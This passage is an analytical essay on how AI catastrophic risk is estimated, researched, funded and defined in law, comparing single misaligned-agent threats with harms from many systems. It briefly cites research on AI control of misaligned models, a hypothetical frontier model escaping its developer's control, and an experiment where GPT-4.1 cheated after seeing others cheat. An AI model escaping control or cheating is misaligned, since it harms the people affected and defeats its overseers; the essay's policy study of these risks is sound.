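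Some of the panel's reasoning is already out of date. One expert called it conservative to expect that by 2030 models would reliably complete engineering tasks that take a person 40 to 80 hours. By November 2026, a year after the final round, the best models could complete tasks of about 40 hours roughly half the time. That is some way from reliable, but experts who shared that forecast might well give higher estimates today.

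### How seriously to take the percentages

A 17% chance of catastrophe within five years is a much weaker claim than it sounds, mainly because $100 billion in losses is enough to count as a catastrophe. Losses of $20 billion a year would reach that threshold in five years. If AI were responsible for 5% of the $442 billion that GASA estimates people lose to scams each year, ordinary fraud alone would pass it.

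The thresholds for money and deaths are also hard to reconcile. Dividing $100 billion by a million deaths gives $100,000 per death, while American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts might have focused on whichever was easiest to imagine. Two experts who both answered 15% may therefore have had very different events in mind.

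Forecasters give much lower figures for larger catastrophes. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Much of the gap must come from the different definition of catastrophe, but some may come from who made the estimates. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Some members of this panel also nominated themselves, and people who choose to work on a risk may be unusually worried about it.

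Different experts rated different risks, so comparing the ratings for misalignment and competition partly means comparing two groups of experts. The experts may also have imagined different precautions, since the survey described the precautions in one sentence.

The panel confirms that experts have not reached a consensus in favor of either threat model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes a similar finding that some experts consider loss of control implausible in the next several years, some consider it likely, and others consider it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

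### What safety researchers publish

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each paper to the topic that fitted it best. Of the 80, 31 were about better ways to train models on human feedback, 19 were about interpretability (working out what the numbers inside a model represent), 10 were about robustness to unusual inputs, and 9 were about tests for dangerous capabilities. None was mainly about the safety of interactions between AI systems.

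That zero exaggerates the gap. Google DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems, and had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation. The count missed this work for mundane reasons, such as a first author from another institution or a title without the right keywords. It also deliberately excluded research on making society more resilient to AI, which would include much of the work on the many-systems model. The figures are now more than two years old, and Google DeepMind researchers have since published *Distributional AGI Safety*.

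The same count included few papers on the most dangerous kind of single agent. Only seven were mainly about power-seeking, honesty or deliberately built examples of misalignment. None was about "control", which means preventing a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Seven is an undercount, because some of the work on human feedback and interpretability could also help with a deceptive agent. But human feedback, the largest category, also makes chatbots more helpful to paying customers.

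Delaney and colleagues think that companies' incentives explain part of this pattern. If several companies' agents cause a disaster together, it may be harder to tell who is to blame than if one company's chatbot had caused it, so each company has less reason to fear for its reputation and regulators have more trouble writing a rule. Joint safety tests might also raise antitrust concerns or require competitors to share secrets. However, customers will want agents that cooperate well, which gives companies a commercial reason to do some of the research. That demand gives companies more reason to prevent clumsy negotiations than to prevent collusion that is profitable.

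In a broader count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as safety and reliability research. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing before release, while attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, had declined. They also found significant gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

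Those gaps include many of the places where harm would build up under the many-systems model. They exist partly because AI companies can see how millions of people use their products, while university researchers usually can't. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outsiders more access. But papers are an imperfect measure of what companies do. For example, staff who close scammers' accounts are working on a harm from cheap AI but may never write a paper about it.

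Academic research on AI safety also extends beyond superintelligence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the literature in *AI Safety for Everyone* and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, such as robustness. Most of this work still examines one system at a time.

### What funders pay for

Funders don't usually sort their grants by threat model, so this section gives a few examples instead of a total. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme that seeks mathematical guarantees about the safety of AI systems. In May 2024, the British government announced £8.5 million for "systemic" AI safety, meaning research on protecting the organisations and infrastructure that AI affects. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on interactions between AI systems, started in 2021 with a commitment of $15 million.

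These three grants show that research on groups of systems has had some dedicated funding for years. They cover different periods and purposes, and are too few to establish a ratio. Each is much smaller than one year's fraud losses.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53 applies to harm from a "single incident". An earlier draft covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. A fraud campaign against two million people could reasonably count as a scheme. In revising the bill, legislators lowered the threshold for deaths and serious injuries from 100 to 50, but they also removed the words that would most easily have covered many small harms.

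The final law's list of crimes includes theft by false pretence, a kind of fraud that roughly describes what a scam chatbot does. But the law counts these crimes only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a gang that supervises its chatbots may fall outside the definition. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the law also excludes risks from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

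The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the European market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. It includes effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", which could cover thousands of small harms from products built on one model. But the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5's training fell below both thresholds.

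Some hypothetical cases show what each definition would probably cover.

| Harm | Catastrophic risk in California? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model escapes its developer's control and disables hospitals, killing 60 people | Yes | Yes |
| A gang uses a small open-weight model to take $1,000 from each of two million people | No, because the model is below the threshold | Probably not, for the same reason |
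| Thousands of employers use one frontier model, which rejects the same good applicants | No, because nobody dies or loses property | Possibly, because it affects rights on a large scale |
| A pricing program adds $25 a month to the rent of four million homes | No | No, because the program is not a general-purpose model |
| Several companies' trading agents cause a market crash | Probably not, unless an agent also commits one of the listed acts | Unclear, because no single model is responsible |

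A single-incident test leaves out most harms that are small for each victim, slow to appear or spread across several developers. It also leaves out lost wages, lost trust and rejected job applications, however widespread they are. Legislators may have had good reason to accept this. A company can prepare for a defined event and report it promptly, but it can't easily predict its share of a decline in public trust. Other laws apply to some of these harms. American competition law has led to changes at RealPage, and the EU regulates hiring software separately as a high-risk use of AI.

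Companies' safety frameworks also concentrate on severe events. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks whether a model could greatly assist with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or its own improvement. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, but the framework doesn't track ordinary fraud. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework, a risk closer to the slow damage that Christiano worries about.

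The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models combines both approaches. It requires companies that sign it to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the model tendencies they should consider. A company could follow that advice by testing its model alongside others, but no single company can test the whole market.

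### Neglected by whom?

*Distributional AGI Safety* argues that most safety methods assume a single system. The laws and the paper counts largely support this. But research on a single system isn't necessarily about preventing a takeover by it. For example, a paper on stopping a chatbot from insulting people studies one system but has little to do with either threat. So researchers' focus on single systems doesn't show that they give too much attention to a highly capable misaligned agent.

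People who hold the single-agent view can also reply that fighting fraud and spam has never depended on AI safety researchers. Banks, police forces, phone companies and email services have been doing it for decades. Victims complain, customers leave and governments hold summits. A misaligned agent that is still behaving well has no victims, so few people outside a small field have had reason to work on it. An extra million dollars would hardly change what the world spends fighting fraud, but it could pay for several researchers in that field.

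This is a strong reply for fraud, although weaker than it was a few years ago, because California and the EU now expect developers to plan for loss of control, and companies that sell agents will lose customers if those agents misbehave. It also doesn't apply to all harms from many systems. A bank has good reason to protect its own customers, but much less reason to find out whether it shares a blind spot with 40 other banks. An employer can't see whom other employers rejected. Even in finance, many regulators were only beginning to track shared dependence on AI in late 2025.

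On the evidence so far, the effort seems to divide roughly like this:

| Problem | Effort by AI safety researchers | Effort by the rest of society |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and spam | Little | A great deal |
| A highly capable misaligned agent | Substantial, but less than the debate suggests | Little until recently |
| Failures shared by many organisations | Little, and mostly measurement | Little outside finance |
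| Harmful interactions between agents | Little, but growing | Very little |

Weak AI in general is therefore not neglected. Shared failures and harmful interactions are more plausibly neglected because it is hard to say who is responsible for them, which is much the same reason Delaney and colleagues give for companies' lack of interest. Saeri and colleagues' panel put most of the responsibility for AI risks on developers of general-purpose models and on governments. The researchers point out that more data won't settle whether, for example, cloud providers should be responsible for interactions between agents, because the question is partly about who ought to be liable. They also warn that when many organisations share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others.

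A neglected problem is the best place to spend money only if the work is also likely to help, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which precautions would be most effective. Some of the measurement, such as tracking shared errors on leaderboards, would be cheap, but persuading employers or banks to reveal their decisions would be much harder.

### Can safer models make groups safer?

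The neglect of group failures matters less where work on individual models also prevents them, as some of it does. If a shared fault stops 1,000 hospitals' scheduling systems on 1% of days, they all fail together three or four times a year. A developer who made the fault ten times rarer would reduce that to about once every three years, without the hospitals having to coordinate. Similarly, teaching a widely used model to refuse to write scams would affect every criminal who relies on it, except those who can retrain an open-weight model. Some good behaviour also persists when models work in groups, as Claude Opus 5.5's honesty did in Vaid's experiments.

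But a model that behaves well by itself may behave badly once it sees others cheat, as GPT-4.1 did in the same experiments. Better obedience also wouldn't prevent harm that owners want or tolerate. For example, a landlord's pricing program can do exactly what the landlord wants and still be bad for tenants.

Safety work on individual models might make shared failures more likely. The largest category in Delaney and colleagues' count was better training on human feedback. Preference training, a method of that kind, raised ρ between copies of one model from 0.56 to 0.80 in Begin and colleagues' tests. With ρ at 0.56, two copies that were each wrong 10% of the time would both be wrong about 6% of the time. With ρ at 0.80, they would both be wrong about 8% of the time if the training did not improve their accuracy. Joint mistakes would become rarer if the training cut each copy's error rate below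 about 7.4%. Whether it helps overall therefore depends on how much it improves accuracy, which a developer could measure.

Competition, unemployment and the concentration of power are harder for developers to address. Saeri and colleagues write that technical safeguards on models cannot resolve the structural causes of such risks, and suggest competition policy and labour protections instead. On their website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they write more cautiously that these problems may be difficult to address through guardrails on models alone. The cautious version fits the survey better. The experts thought cost-effective precautions of all kinds would more than halve the catastrophic risk from competitive dynamics, but the survey did not measure how much of that reduction would come from changing the models and how much from changing the rules.
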